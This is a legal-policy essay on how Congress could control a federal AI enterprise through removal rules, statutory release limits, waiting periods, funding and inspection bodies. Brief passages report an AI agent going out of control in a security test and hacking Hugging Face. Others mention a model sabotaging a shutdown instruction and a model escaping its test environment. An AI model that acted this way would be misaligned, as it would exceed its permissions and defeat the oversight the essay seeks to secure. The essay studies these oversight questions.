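Altman's proposed 5 percent stake would leave each company private. Its chief executive would not be a federal officer, and neither the President nor Congress could dismiss them. Someone in the government would still have to decide whether to sell the shares and how to vote them, and *Springer* has no exception for small holdings. The same limit applies to a golden share. Congress can attach rules to one in advance, but an executive official would have to decide when to use it.

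Congress could avoid giving anyone that discretion by providing in statute that the government's shares carry no vote, or that the official who holds them must vote them in the same proportions as the other shareholders. Either rule would keep a President from using a small stake to pressure a company, and neither would involve Congress in managing it.

### The argument from the banks

Supporters of a looser rule would first cite the national banks, which Congress placed largely beyond the President's control in the early years of the Constitution.

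Chief Justice Roberts told the history of the early national banks in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Because people would not trust money that politicians could create at will, it then chartered the Bank of North America, which private stockholders ran. In 1791 the First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States on a similar plan. The government owned part of the bank, but its directors answered only to the private stockholders. Hamilton insisted on "a private not a public Direction" because even a suspicion of political meddling could ruin the bank's credit.

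The Second Bank, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors. The President appointed five and could remove them, and private stockholders chose the other 20. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the bank's charter in 1832.

Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Commercial banks own its twelve regional banks. The President appoints the seven governors in Washington to 14-year terms with the Senate's consent, and may remove them only for cause.

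An advocate could say much the same about AI. People who would not trust a politically controlled currency might not trust a politically controlled chatbot either, because a President could have its answers slanted or its users' conversations searched. If Congress could put a bank outside the President's control to protect confidence in money, perhaps it could do the same with an AI company to protect confidence in its models' answers.

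In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court left open exceptions for chartered bodies without governmental power and for work traditionally done outside the executive branch. These exceptions offer some support for looser limits on a corporation.

### What Cook decided

*Cook* is the only case since *Slaughter* in which the Court has recognized such an exception, and published summaries give different impressions of how far the ruling went. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Lower courts let her stay in office while she sued. On June 29, 2026, the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to suspend the order that let her stay.

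Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), a law firm's summary from that day, said Cook stayed because the President had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) also described the ruling as a narrow one about her right to argue her case. A week later, however, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) included a much broader holding in its list, that the governors' protection from dismissal is constitutional.

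The opinion supports both accounts. Roberts wrote that he was deciding the application on a narrow procedural ground. But Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the protection itself was unconstitutional, and in response Roberts held that it was valid because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the early banks, which kept monetary policy out of politics.

The government had not challenged the protection in this case, so neither side had briefed the issue. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the Court should not have decided it. Justice Kavanaugh replied that after *Slaughter* the Federal Reserve either could remain independent or could not, and that even temporary doubt might destabilize the economy.

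A future litigant could argue that this part of the opinion was unnecessary to the result and therefore does not bind later courts. That argument seems unlikely to succeed. The five justices who joined the opinion described it as "upholding the constitutionality of the Federal Reserve", and lower courts will follow it.

The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong or whether the allegation would justify dismissing her. The President may try again if he first gives her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline.

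### How far the exception reaches

Roberts limited the exception in a footnote, writing that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Congress therefore could not expect to protect the managers of an AI enterprise by making the enterprise a division of the Federal Reserve.

The history behind the exception is also disputed. Thomas argued that the early banks had no sovereign power and regulated no one, whereas the Federal Reserve's governors write binding rules and can fine some banks $1 million a day. He added that the 1913 law's drafters modeled it on Germany's central bank. Barrett found the two June decisions hard to reconcile, and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. She also asked whether the Federal Reserve was unique, and noted that the majority did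 not say.

Thomas and Barrett are more convincing on how closely the Federal Reserve resembles the early banks, but that does not help an AI enterprise qualify for an exception. On the majority's view, an exception needs a founding-era tradition, and on Thomas's, even the Federal Reserve should not have an exception.

The Congressional Research Service expects courts to look for similar founding-era examples when other agencies claim protection. The closest examples for an AI developer weigh against protection. In 1794 Congress created national armories to make weapons and had the President appoint their superintendents. The Post Office sold a service to the public, much as an AI company does, and the Supreme Court upheld the President's removal of a postmaster in *Myers*.

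The exception fits an AI developer worst when the developer has power over others. The enterprise might, for example, decide which private companies may release powerful models, inspect their data centers and fine those that don't comply. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". The exception would be no easier to defend for military work. If the enterprise's models helped the Pentagon choose targets or break into foreign networks, its managers would be taking part in operations that the President directs as commander in chief.

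A purely commercial company is a harder case. Suppose Congress charters a company that sells chatbot subscriptions and has no authority over anyone. The government owns a fifth of it, and private investors choose 20 of its 25 directors. Its ownership and board would closely resemble those of the Second Bank. It would probably not be part of the government under *Lebron*, and the President would have no general power to dismiss its chief executive.

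If the government owned the whole company, the argument would be much weaker. The directors could still say they had no power over private parties, a point *Slaughter* does not squarely address. But *Springer* treats appointing the managers of public property as executive work, and in *Morgan* an appeals court let the President dismiss the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which sold electricity. A court would probably follow those cases.

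A frontier developer would also be unlikely to stay purely commercial. A model that writes good software can often find the flaws in other people's software, which is why Anthropic limited access to Mythos. A company selling such a model has to decide who may have what is effectively a weapon, and the government would be unlikely to leave that decision to the company's commercial staff.

Congress could put the two kinds of work in different bodies. An agency under the President could handle licensing, military work and access to dangerous models, and a company with mostly private shareholders could sell the other services. The computing utility that Schneier and Sanders propose would have a better claim to independence than their research laboratory, because renting out computers involves fewer decisions about what a model may do.

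### Independence from Congress too

Even if a court extended the bank exception to an AI company, Congress would not control its managers. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court said that, short of impeachment, only the President can decide to remove a Federal Reserve governor.

The early banks were independent of Congress as well. Private stockholders chose most of the Second Bank's directors, and neither the Speaker nor any committee helped choose any of them. The regional airport authority, which Virginia had chartered, was also outside the President's control, but members of Congress still could not veto its decisions.

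Copying the Federal Reserve could even leave Congress with less control over the AI company than it now has over ordinary agencies. Roberts relied partly on the fact that the Federal Reserve sets its own budget without congressional approval. An AI company that needed annual appropriations would therefore have a weaker claim to the exception. One that funded itself would have a stronger claim, but the appropriations committees would lose their most effective means of influencing it. Members who want an independent AI company because they distrust the President would also have to decide whether they trust the company without annual funding bills.

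Congress would keep its power over the charter, which could define the company's purpose, forbid certain uses of its models and set an expiration date. The First Bank's charter ran for 20 years, and in 1811 the House refused by a single vote to renew it. The Senate tied, and the Vice President broke the tie against the bank, so no bill reached President Madison. Five years later, after a war and severe financial trouble, Congress chartered the Second Bank.

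## Can Congress block a particular decision, such as the release of a model?

Congress can block a particular decision by a federal AI enterprise, but only by passing a law. If the President wants a model released, blocking it usually takes two-thirds of each house, enough to override a veto. Congress had an easier method, the legislative veto, which let one or both houses cancel an executive decision by resolution, until the Supreme Court ended it in 1983. Congress now does better to prohibit a release until the enterprise has met certain conditions, because a President who wants to skip them would then need a new law.

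### The House votes to deport a student

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States to study in 1966 and stayed after his visa ran out in 1972. In June 1974 an immigration judge let him remain because he had lived in the country for seven years, was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. The law required the Attorney General to report each such decision to Congress, and either house could then cancel it by resolution until the end of its next session.

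Congress did nothing for a year and a half. On December 12, 1975, a week before the deadline, a House subcommittee chairman introduced a resolution against Chadha and five others, chosen from 340 cases. The House passed it four days later without debate or a recorded vote, and members had no printed text to read. The Senate did not vote, and the resolution never went to the President.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the veto by seven votes to two in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Chief Justice Burger, writing for six justices, reasoned that the resolution had changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, since the Attorney General now had to deport a man he had allowed to stay. Without the veto clause, Congress could have done that only by passing a law, if at all. Burger added that the Constitution lists the occasions when one house may bind others by acting alone, such as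 impeachment and the Senate's vote on a nominee, and the veto was not among them. He was willing to assume that the veto was useful, but thought the framers had ranked other values above efficiency.

Two weeks later the Court applied the same rule to a Federal Trade Commission regulation that both houses had rejected. A legislative veto is therefore unconstitutional even if both houses approve it, unless the President has a chance to refuse it. A clause letting Congress cancel the release of a federal AI model by concurrent resolution would be invalid because such resolutions do not go to the President.

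In INS v. Chadha, the Court struck out the veto clause and left the rest of the immigration law in force, so the Attorney General kept the power to let people stay and Congress lost its check. Justice Rehnquist objected that Congress had repeatedly refused to give the executive that power unchecked. If an AI statute let the director release models "unless either house objects," a court could likewise strike the objection clause and leave the director's power to release them unchecked. Congress could prevent that by including a fallback, as it did in the 1985 deficit law, which set out a substitute procedure in case a court struck down the original.

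### What White thought Congress had lost

Justice White, in dissent, counted nearly 200 laws with some kind of legislative veto. He thought the ruling left Congress with a "Hobson's choice" between trying to write laws detailed enough for every situation and handing the decisions to unelected officials. The veto had let Congress delegate a power and keep a check on how officials used it. Presidents had often accepted that bargain, and Herbert Hoover had proposed a version of it when he wanted authority to reorganize the government. Later Presidents sent Congress 115 reorganization plans under such laws, and Congress rejected 23.

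An appendix to the dissent lists the vetoes then in force. Of the bodies they covered, the one most like an AI enterprise was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to finance substitutes for imported oil. Either house could block its proposed loans and some of its acquisitions.

White also argued that the veto worked much like ordinary legislation. Under the immigration law, a deportable person could stay permanently only if the Attorney General approved and neither the House nor the Senate objected, so any of the three could refuse, just as if Congress were considering a bill to let that person stay. Burger answered that Congress cannot make law by keeping silent. White also found it odd that agencies could write rules with the force of law while Congress could not keep a check on them. Burger replied that an agency must stay within its statute and courts can enforce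 that limit, whereas the veto had no such limit.

Burger's reading of the text is more convincing, but White was right about the consequences. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let both houses end an emergency without the President's agreement. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In 2019 the House voted 245–182 and the Senate 59–41 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Those votes would have ended the emergency under the original act, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

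### The clauses that Congress kept writing

Congress went on enacting legislative vetoes anyway. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher counted more than 400 new ones by 2005, most of them requiring an agency to get a committee's approval before it moved money or started a project. These clauses are plainly invalid, because a committee has even less claim to make law than a whole house. Presidents sign the bills and announce that they will treat the clauses as requests for notice, but agencies mostly comply with the clauses as written.

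In 1984 President Reagan objected to clauses that let NASA exceed certain spending caps with the approval of the appropriations committees. The House committee offered to drop the arrangement, but NASA would then have needed a new law each time it wanted to exceed a cap. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, then wrote to the committees proposing that the agency not exceed the caps without their approval.

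A committee chair might get a similar promise from the director of an AI enterprise. It would probably last as long as the director needed favors from the committee. But a President determined to release a model could replace the director.

### Writing the rule first

Congress has a much stronger legal position when it puts the limit in the statute. It could provide that nobody may release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model can break into well-defended computer networks, and that nobody may release a model that scores above a stated level. Neither the enterprise nor the President would have authority to ignore this. An executive officer would have to decide whether the model had passed.

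Legislators would face the difficulty White described, because they would be choosing tests for abilities that no model has yet, and a test that looks demanding in January may be useless by summer. Congress could name the danger and let an officer update the test, but an officer who answers to the President could also make the test easier to pass. To prevent that, Congress could let the officer tighten the test at any time but require a new law to loosen it.

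A rule also needs somebody who can enforce it. In *Chadha*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it knew of no court that had reviewed a decision to let a deportable person stay, because nobody involved had both a reason and a right to appeal. A premature release would raise a similar problem. The enterprise and its customers would have no reason to sue, and the people in danger could not yet show any harm. Congress could authorize lawsuits, but federal courts would still require a plaintiff with a real injury. A private developer that had lost sales while its own model went through the same test might qualify.

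### Thirty days in March

Congress can also require the enterprise to announce a release and then wait before carrying it out. *Chadha* itself approved such report-and-wait provisions, citing a 1941 decision about rules of court procedure that could not take effect until Congress had time to examine them. In 1973 Congress used such a waiting period to delay new rules of evidence, which it later rewrote.

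The waiting period is of little use if a resolution to block the decision can sit in committee until the period ends. Congress therefore often adds fast procedures that force the committee to give up the resolution after a few days, limit debate and prevent a filibuster, so a simple majority of the Senate can pass it. Suppose an AI statute does all this, and the director plans to publish a model's weights.

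- **March 1, 2027:** The director notifies Congress, and a 30-day wait begins.
- **March 16:** The House passes a joint resolution of disapproval, 240–195.
- **March 18:** The Senate passes it, 54–46.
- **March 19:** The resolution reaches the President, who has ten days to act, not counting Sundays.
- **March 31:** The President vetoes it on the last day allowed, which is also the last day of the wait.
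- **April 1:** The director may lawfully publish the weights.

Congress acted quickly here but still failed to block the release. If every member votes, overriding the veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Congress is 50 votes short in the House and 13 short in the Senate. Even with those votes, the override would come after anyone in the world could have downloaded the model.

A recess would make a decision even harder to block. Under the arms-sale law, the 30 days keep running while Congress is away, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). An AI director under the same rule could send the notice just before the August recess.

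Congress could require a 60-day wait before every publication of weights. It could also extend the wait after a veto until it has had a chance to override, as the Congressional Review Act does for major regulations. This extension would be somewhat riskier, because a challenger could argue that Congress was prolonging a ban by its own vote, without a law.

### Fifty years of arms sales

Arms sales provide the best evidence of how often disapproval works. A 1974 law let both houses block a sale by concurrent resolution, and in 1986 Congress replaced this with a joint resolution. By December 2024, members had introduced 298 resolutions of the two kinds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024). None blocked a sale, though one became law in 1985 and led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan.

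The total overstates how hard Congress tried. Senators introduced 61 of the resolutions on a single day in September 1976, and most never left committee. *Chadha* cannot fully explain the failure to block sales, because Congress had not blocked one in the nine years before the ruling either. It came closest in 1981, when the House voted 301–111 against selling radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia but the Senate sided with Reagan, 52–48.

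The veto did decide a later case. In 1986 both houses voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, with 73 senators opposed. Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the most controversial missiles from the package, and the Senate then fell one vote short of overriding him. The threat of disapproval had still changed the sale. Administrations also consult committee leaders before giving formal notice, and sometimes delay or alter a sale as a result. An AI director facing a 30-day wait would have reason to do the same.

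Congress has more time to block an arms sale than to block the publication of a model's weights. Kerr (2024), in *Arms Sales*, notes that Congress can pass a law to stop or change a sale until the moment of delivery, which for aircraft may be years away. Published weights are available to everyone at once. If the enterprise instead keeps a model on its own servers and sells access, Congress can still order it withdrawn later, so a shorter waiting period before release would be reasonable.

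The arms-sale law also lets the President skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. The Trump administration did this in 2019 for 22 sales, worth about $8 billion, to Saudi Arabia and two other countries. An AI statute will need some exception, since hospitals under cyberattack might urgently need a model that finds software flaws. Congress could let the exception cover only release to named recipients, not publication of the weights.

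### Making silence mean no

A stricter statute would forbid a release unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Such a resolution goes through both houses and to the President, so it satisfies *Chadha*. A 1974 law already takes this approach to spending, which a President can permanently cancel only if Congress passes a law to do so.

In the March example, the 240 representatives who opposed the release could now stop it by voting no. The House could also stop it by never holding a vote. This gives each house nearly the same power it had under the legislative veto, except that doing nothing now blocks the decision.

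| | Notice, 30-day wait and disapproval | Approval required |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress never votes | The release becomes legal | The release stays illegal |
| Votes to stop a release the President wants, at full attendance | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 218 in the House or 51 in the Senate |
| Delay to a release that Congress supports | 30 days | Probably several weeks |
| Delay to a release that one house opposes | 30 days | Until that house changes its mind |

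Approval can be slow even when the President's party controls Congress. On June 3, 2025, President Trump asked Congress to cancel about $9 billion in spending. Republicans held both houses and fast-track procedures applied, but the bill did not become law until July 24. Seven weeks is a long time for a developer that releases a model every few months, and a hostile Congress might never approve a release.

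Congress would also have to avoid taking on more requests than it could handle. In 1948 it required both houses to approve each decision to let a deportable person stay. Within a year the House Judiciary Committee reported that this was "not workable", because the Attorney General was sending thousands of cases a year. A federal AI enterprise might have only a few major releases a year, but it would also issue many small updates and security fixes. Congress could require approval only for publishing the weights of the enterprise's most capable models, and require just notice and a waiting period for everything else.

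A challenger might argue that voting on one model at a time amounts to running the enterprise. This argument would probably fail, because each approval would be a law. It would be stronger if the statute required Congress's approval before the armed forces could use a model in a military operation, since the President is commander in chief.

The better objection to letting Congress block a release is practical. Members could hold up a good model until the enterprise promised their district a data center, and few would want to be on record approving a model that later did serious harm.

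### The shutdown bills now before Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), the most prominent shutdown bill of 2026, leaves the decision to the executive branch. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said that one of its AI agents had gone out of control during a security test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026).

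Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Developers would have 15 days to report serious incidents. These include unintended conduct that kills ten or more people and a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and developers that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

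The bill, as its sponsors describe it, gives Congress no part in these orders. The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would do little about a first release, because it covers systems that a company already offers to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants to pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027.

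A power like this would be a weak check on a federal AI enterprise, because the Secretary and the enterprise's director would both answer to the President. Congress could require notice of every order within a day or two. It could also impose a waiting period on any order to restart a dangerous model, but it should not make anyone wait before shutting a model down.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would give Congress a small role. It would set up a federal program to evaluate advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition by rule, but Congress would have to approve it. Under *Chadha*, Congress would have to do so by passing a law.

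### When the enterprise earns its own money

Under the Constitution, no one can spend Treasury money without an appropriation from Congress, and Congress can attach conditions, such as a ban on using the money to release untested models. The President can veto a spending bill, but the enterprise may then run out of money, so Presidents often sign bills containing conditions they dislike. Most such conditions last only a year, so Congress has to pass them again to keep them in force.

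This power shrinks as the enterprise's own income grows. Suppose the enterprise spends $20 billion a year, mostly on computing, and earns $15 billion from subscriptions. Federal agencies must normally pay what they earn into the Treasury, and under that rule the enterprise would need Congress to appropriate the full $20 billion. If its statute lets it keep the revenue, it needs only $5 billion from Congress, and nothing if sales rise by a third.

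Congress is allowed to give up annual control in this way. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the Federal Reserve each year without a new vote. But Congress can also let an enterprise keep its revenue while limiting its spending each year, as it does for the Export-Import Bank's administrative costs. Congress would need to limit borrowing too, because the enterprise could otherwise borrow to replace the money Congress withheld. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, may have no more than $30 billion in bonds outstanding.

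None of this would work well on a company with private shareholders, because the company's revenue never belonged to the Treasury. Congress could still forbid a release by ordinary law, but it would have no annual budget to bargain over.

Withholding money is also a poor way to stop a single release at the last minute, because publishing the finished weights costs almost nothing. Training a frontier model is very expensive, so Congress would have more influence if it attached conditions to the money for the training run.

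### Permission that runs out

*Chadha* expressly left Congress free to put time limits on an agency's authority. Burger noted in his opinion that Madison expected Congress to set such limits on doubtful laws, so that they would need renewal instead of repeal.

Congress could set an expiry date on permission to release a class of models, as well as on a manager's general power. For example, it might let the enterprise spend two years releasing models below a stated level of capability. A more powerful model, or any new release after the two years, would need a new law. Congress would then vote on broad categories every two years, which it is better equipped to do than to judge a single model in 30 days.

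Such permissions sometimes lapse. In March 2020, a part of the Patriot Act that the FBI used to obtain business records expired because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on a renewal.

For an AI enterprise, the hard choice is whether the expiry should also apply to models already in use. If it stops only new releases, the President can tolerate it for a while. If it also ends access to existing models, hospitals, companies and federal agencies lose them on the same day, which would make it hard for Congress to refuse a renewal.

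## How closely can Congress inspect and audit the enterprise?

Congress can inspect a federal AI enterprise very closely, provided that the people it appoints only gather information and report it. *Buckley* allows congressional leaders to choose such people, and *Slaughter* did not change that part of the ruling. Congress watched an earlier dangerous federal monopoly this way from 1946 to 1977, when a single committee followed almost everything the government did with atomic energy. The harder limits are practical. A President can withhold documents for years, and few people who work for Congress could judge a frontier model's test results.

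### A committee for the atomic monopoly

After Hiroshima, the War Department drafted a bill to create a powerful atomic agency and severely limit the President's power to dismiss its leaders. President Truman endorsed the bill, then privately withdrew his support. A rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut let the President dismiss the commissioners and set up a joint committee of Congress to monitor them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act is a useful precedent after *Slaughter* because Congress left dismissal to the President and relied on monitoring the agency.

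The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a five-member Atomic Energy Commission control of the material for bombs and reactors. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each house, and no more than five from each house could belong to the same party. The act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. Timing mattered as much as completeness, because the committee expected to hear about decisions before the commission made them.

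The committee employed about 20 people when most committees could have only four professional staff and six clerks. It set its own salaries and could borrow the commission's employees and facilities. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions on the subject. The committee could also classify information that came from its own members and staff.

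Few others in Congress knew what the joint committee knew. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out when he joined the joint committee in 1971.

This knowledge gave the committee great influence. One observer credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from opponents in the Navy. From 1951 Congress also required the commission to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait 30 days before acting. The Congressional Research Service classes these provisions as legislative vetoes, which are no longer lawful, but a waiting period alone would still be.

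The duty to inform did not guarantee compliance. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953, also advised President Eisenhower and withheld some information to keep that advice confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led a bitter fight against him, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. The committee agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured it that he shared its view of how to run the commission.

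### Inspectors who wanted the program to succeed

The committee's members knew a lot about nuclear power, but nearly all of them wanted more of it. They pressed a cautious commission to expand its programs, and some members lost track of who was in charge. Representative Craig Hosmer complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

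By the early 1970s, critics were asking whether one agency could both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1974 Congress replaced the commission with a safety regulator and a research agency. The committee had much the same conflict, and in 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

An AI committee could easily develop the same problem. Its members might come to see the enterprise's lead over China as their own achievement, and they would hear about safety problems mainly from people who wanted the next model released. The joint committee's secrecy made its problem worse, because other committees lacked the facts to question its judgment. Congress should copy the duty to inform and the large staff, but have the same reports go to at least two committees with different interests, such as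 those handling defense and civil liberties.

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested in 2004 that Congress oversee intelligence through a joint committee modeled on the atomic committee, but Congress did not create one. "Nobody wants to serve on a joint committee," a senior Senate Republican aide said in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004). The atomic committee had avoided that problem by letting its members keep all their other committee assignments.

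### The same duty for intelligence agencies

When Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the same law reassigned its functions (U.S. Congress, 1977). The text in Counsel Stack's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* shows that the committee's successors must also be kept "fully and currently informed". In 1980 Congress put the same words into the law on intelligence oversight. Intelligence agencies must tell the House and Senate intelligence committees about significant planned activities and significant failures. The current law adds that an activity can begin without the committees' approval, which avoids the legislative veto problem in *Chadha*.

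In an emergency, the law lets the President limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress: the party leaders of each house and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. Presidents have also delayed notice. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Members learned of the sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. The Justice Department then argued that the law left the President wide discretion over when to give notice.

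An AI statute should therefore name the events that require a report and set a deadline for each. The director might have 24 hours to report a theft of model weights, a model's escape from its test environment, or a test score above a danger level set in the statute. A very large training run might require a week's notice. After *Slaughter* the President could dismiss a director who reported an event against orders, but the next director would have the same duty. The sudden dismissal would also give the committees a reason to ask questions.

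### Who would do the inspecting

Congress could use several bodies at once. The last row describes an office that does not yet exist.

| Body | Who chooses its leaders | What it may demand | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of Congress | The members of each house | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Give the enterprise orders |
| Government Accountability Office | The President, with the Senate's consent | Agency records, and it may sue for most of them | Make its findings binding |
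| Auditor of a government corporation | Usually the corporation's inspector general | Financial records | Decide how the corporation spends money |
| Panel on the 2008 model | Congressional leaders | Official data, but without a subpoena | Veto or delay a decision |
| Congress's own testing office | Congressional leaders | Access to models and test records, if the statute grants it | Approve or forbid a release |

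GAO already audits the whole government. It works at the request of committees or because a law requires it, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. If an agency refuses to produce records, GAO can generally sue, but not for records of work that the President has designated as foreign intelligence. The President or the budget director can also block a suit over some internal deliberations. In 2002 a judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, ruling that GAO had suffered no injury that entitled it to sue. Congress reaffirmed the right to sue in 2017, but a court might still raise the same objection. An AI enterprise with a large intelligence business could keep GAO from auditing much of what worries Congress most, unless the enterprise's own statute grants access.

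GAO's leadership is also uncertain. Orice Williams Brown has been acting Comptroller General since December 30, 2025. CREW's *One of the last remaining checks on presidential power is leaving office* explains that only the departing Comptroller General may choose an acting one. President Trump therefore could not install a temporary head, but the permanent post still depends on a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. A bill introduced in December 2025 would change how the Comptroller General gets the job, but The Lobby News records no vote on it. Whoever leads GAO, Congress should write regular audits of the AI enterprise into the statute, because a Comptroller General could more easily neglect a committee's request than a legal requirement.

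The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 would add a yearly review of the enterprise's finances. Each wholly owned government corporation sends the President a business-style budget, which then goes to Congress. The corporation's inspector general, or an outside auditor chosen by the inspector general, audits its accounts. The Comptroller General may review that audit or conduct a separate one, including at a committee's request. These audits would be especially useful if the enterprise funded itself through subscriptions and no longer needed annual appropriations, because they would show how much it was borrowing and spending on computing. They would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The act covers only the corporations it lists, so Congress would have to add the enterprise to the list.

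The panel in the table is modeled on the one Congress created in 2008 to oversee the Treasury's $700 billion bank rescue. The Speaker, the Senate Majority Leader and the two minority leaders each chose a member, and the Speaker and the Majority Leader jointly chose a fifth after consulting the minority. Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, led the panel. In February 2009 it reported that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for assets worth about $176 billion. Jeb Hensarling, a sitting Republican representative, could serve on the panel because it had no power over the Treasury's decisions.

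An AI panel could have stronger tools, such as subpoena power. Congress gave that power in 2009 to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, after congressional leaders chose its ten members. A statute should also provide a way to break deadlocks. In 2020 Congress set up a similar commission to oversee emergency pandemic lending, but it never had a chair because the Speaker and the Senate Majority Leader did not agree on one.

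None of these bodies is set up to test a frontier model. The closest Congress has had to one that could was the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote technical studies from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A new office would need to run its own experiments, with access to the training records as well as the finished model. It could work inside the enterprise's data centers so that the weights stayed there, then publish a summary and give the committees a classified version.

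The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan House draft bill, would have the Secretary of Commerce establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate AI systems and choose its director. This arrangement makes sense for testing private companies' models, but if the government owned the developer, the center and the enterprise would answer to the same President. Congress would need a second set of results from people the President could not dismiss.

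### The fight over the Library of Congress

The President's power to dismiss such people is now in dispute. On May 8, 2025, President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, then named Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General, as acting Librarian. Two days later Blanche dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Library's Copyright Office. Her office had just released a report that questioned some AI companies' use of copyrighted work to train models.

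Perlmutter sued, arguing that the Library belongs to the legislative branch, so the law on filling vacancies in executive agencies did not let Trump put Blanche in charge of it. A trial judge refused to reinstate her while the case continued, but the D.C. Circuit agreed to do so in September 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche*. The judges divided two to one. Judge Florence Pan, whose opinion TribLive quotes, compared the dismissal to a President "trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk". Judge Justin Walker, dissenting, thought that Perlmutter exercised executive power.

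Both judges had a point, because the Copyright Office advises Congress but also registers copyrights and helps write binding rules. In a brief order on June 30, 2026, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let Perlmutter stay in office. The Court said the order was "not a ruling on the merits", as IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) reports. The administration has since urged the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her during the appeal, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

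*Slaughter* probably weakens Perlmutter's case if the courts reach the constitutional question. Reid (2026), in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, points out that the decision treats rulemaking and deciding cases within an agency as executive work, and the Copyright Office does some of both. But the Court did not say how to treat an agency that mixes executive work with work for Congress. Reid thinks Perlmutter's best argument is the narrower one about the vacancies law. Even if that argument succeeded, it would not protect her for long, because a new Librarian confirmed by the Senate could lawfully replace her.

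A drafter can avoid most of this uncertainty by keeping an inspection office free of executive work. If the office that tests the enterprise's models also licensed them, the President could claim the right to control the whole office, including the part that advises Congress. Calling the office a legislative-branch agency would not be enough to defeat that claim. GAO is somewhat exposed to the same argument because its handling of contract complaints can pause an agency's purchase.

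The House has passed the *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*, which would separate the two kinds of work at the Library. Senior committee members from both parties would recommend three candidates for Librarian. The four party leaders of the House and Senate would choose one by majority vote and could dismiss the Librarian the same way. The Copyright Office would leave the Library, and the President would appoint its head with the Senate's consent. Congressional committees would suggest three candidates, but the President could choose someone else.

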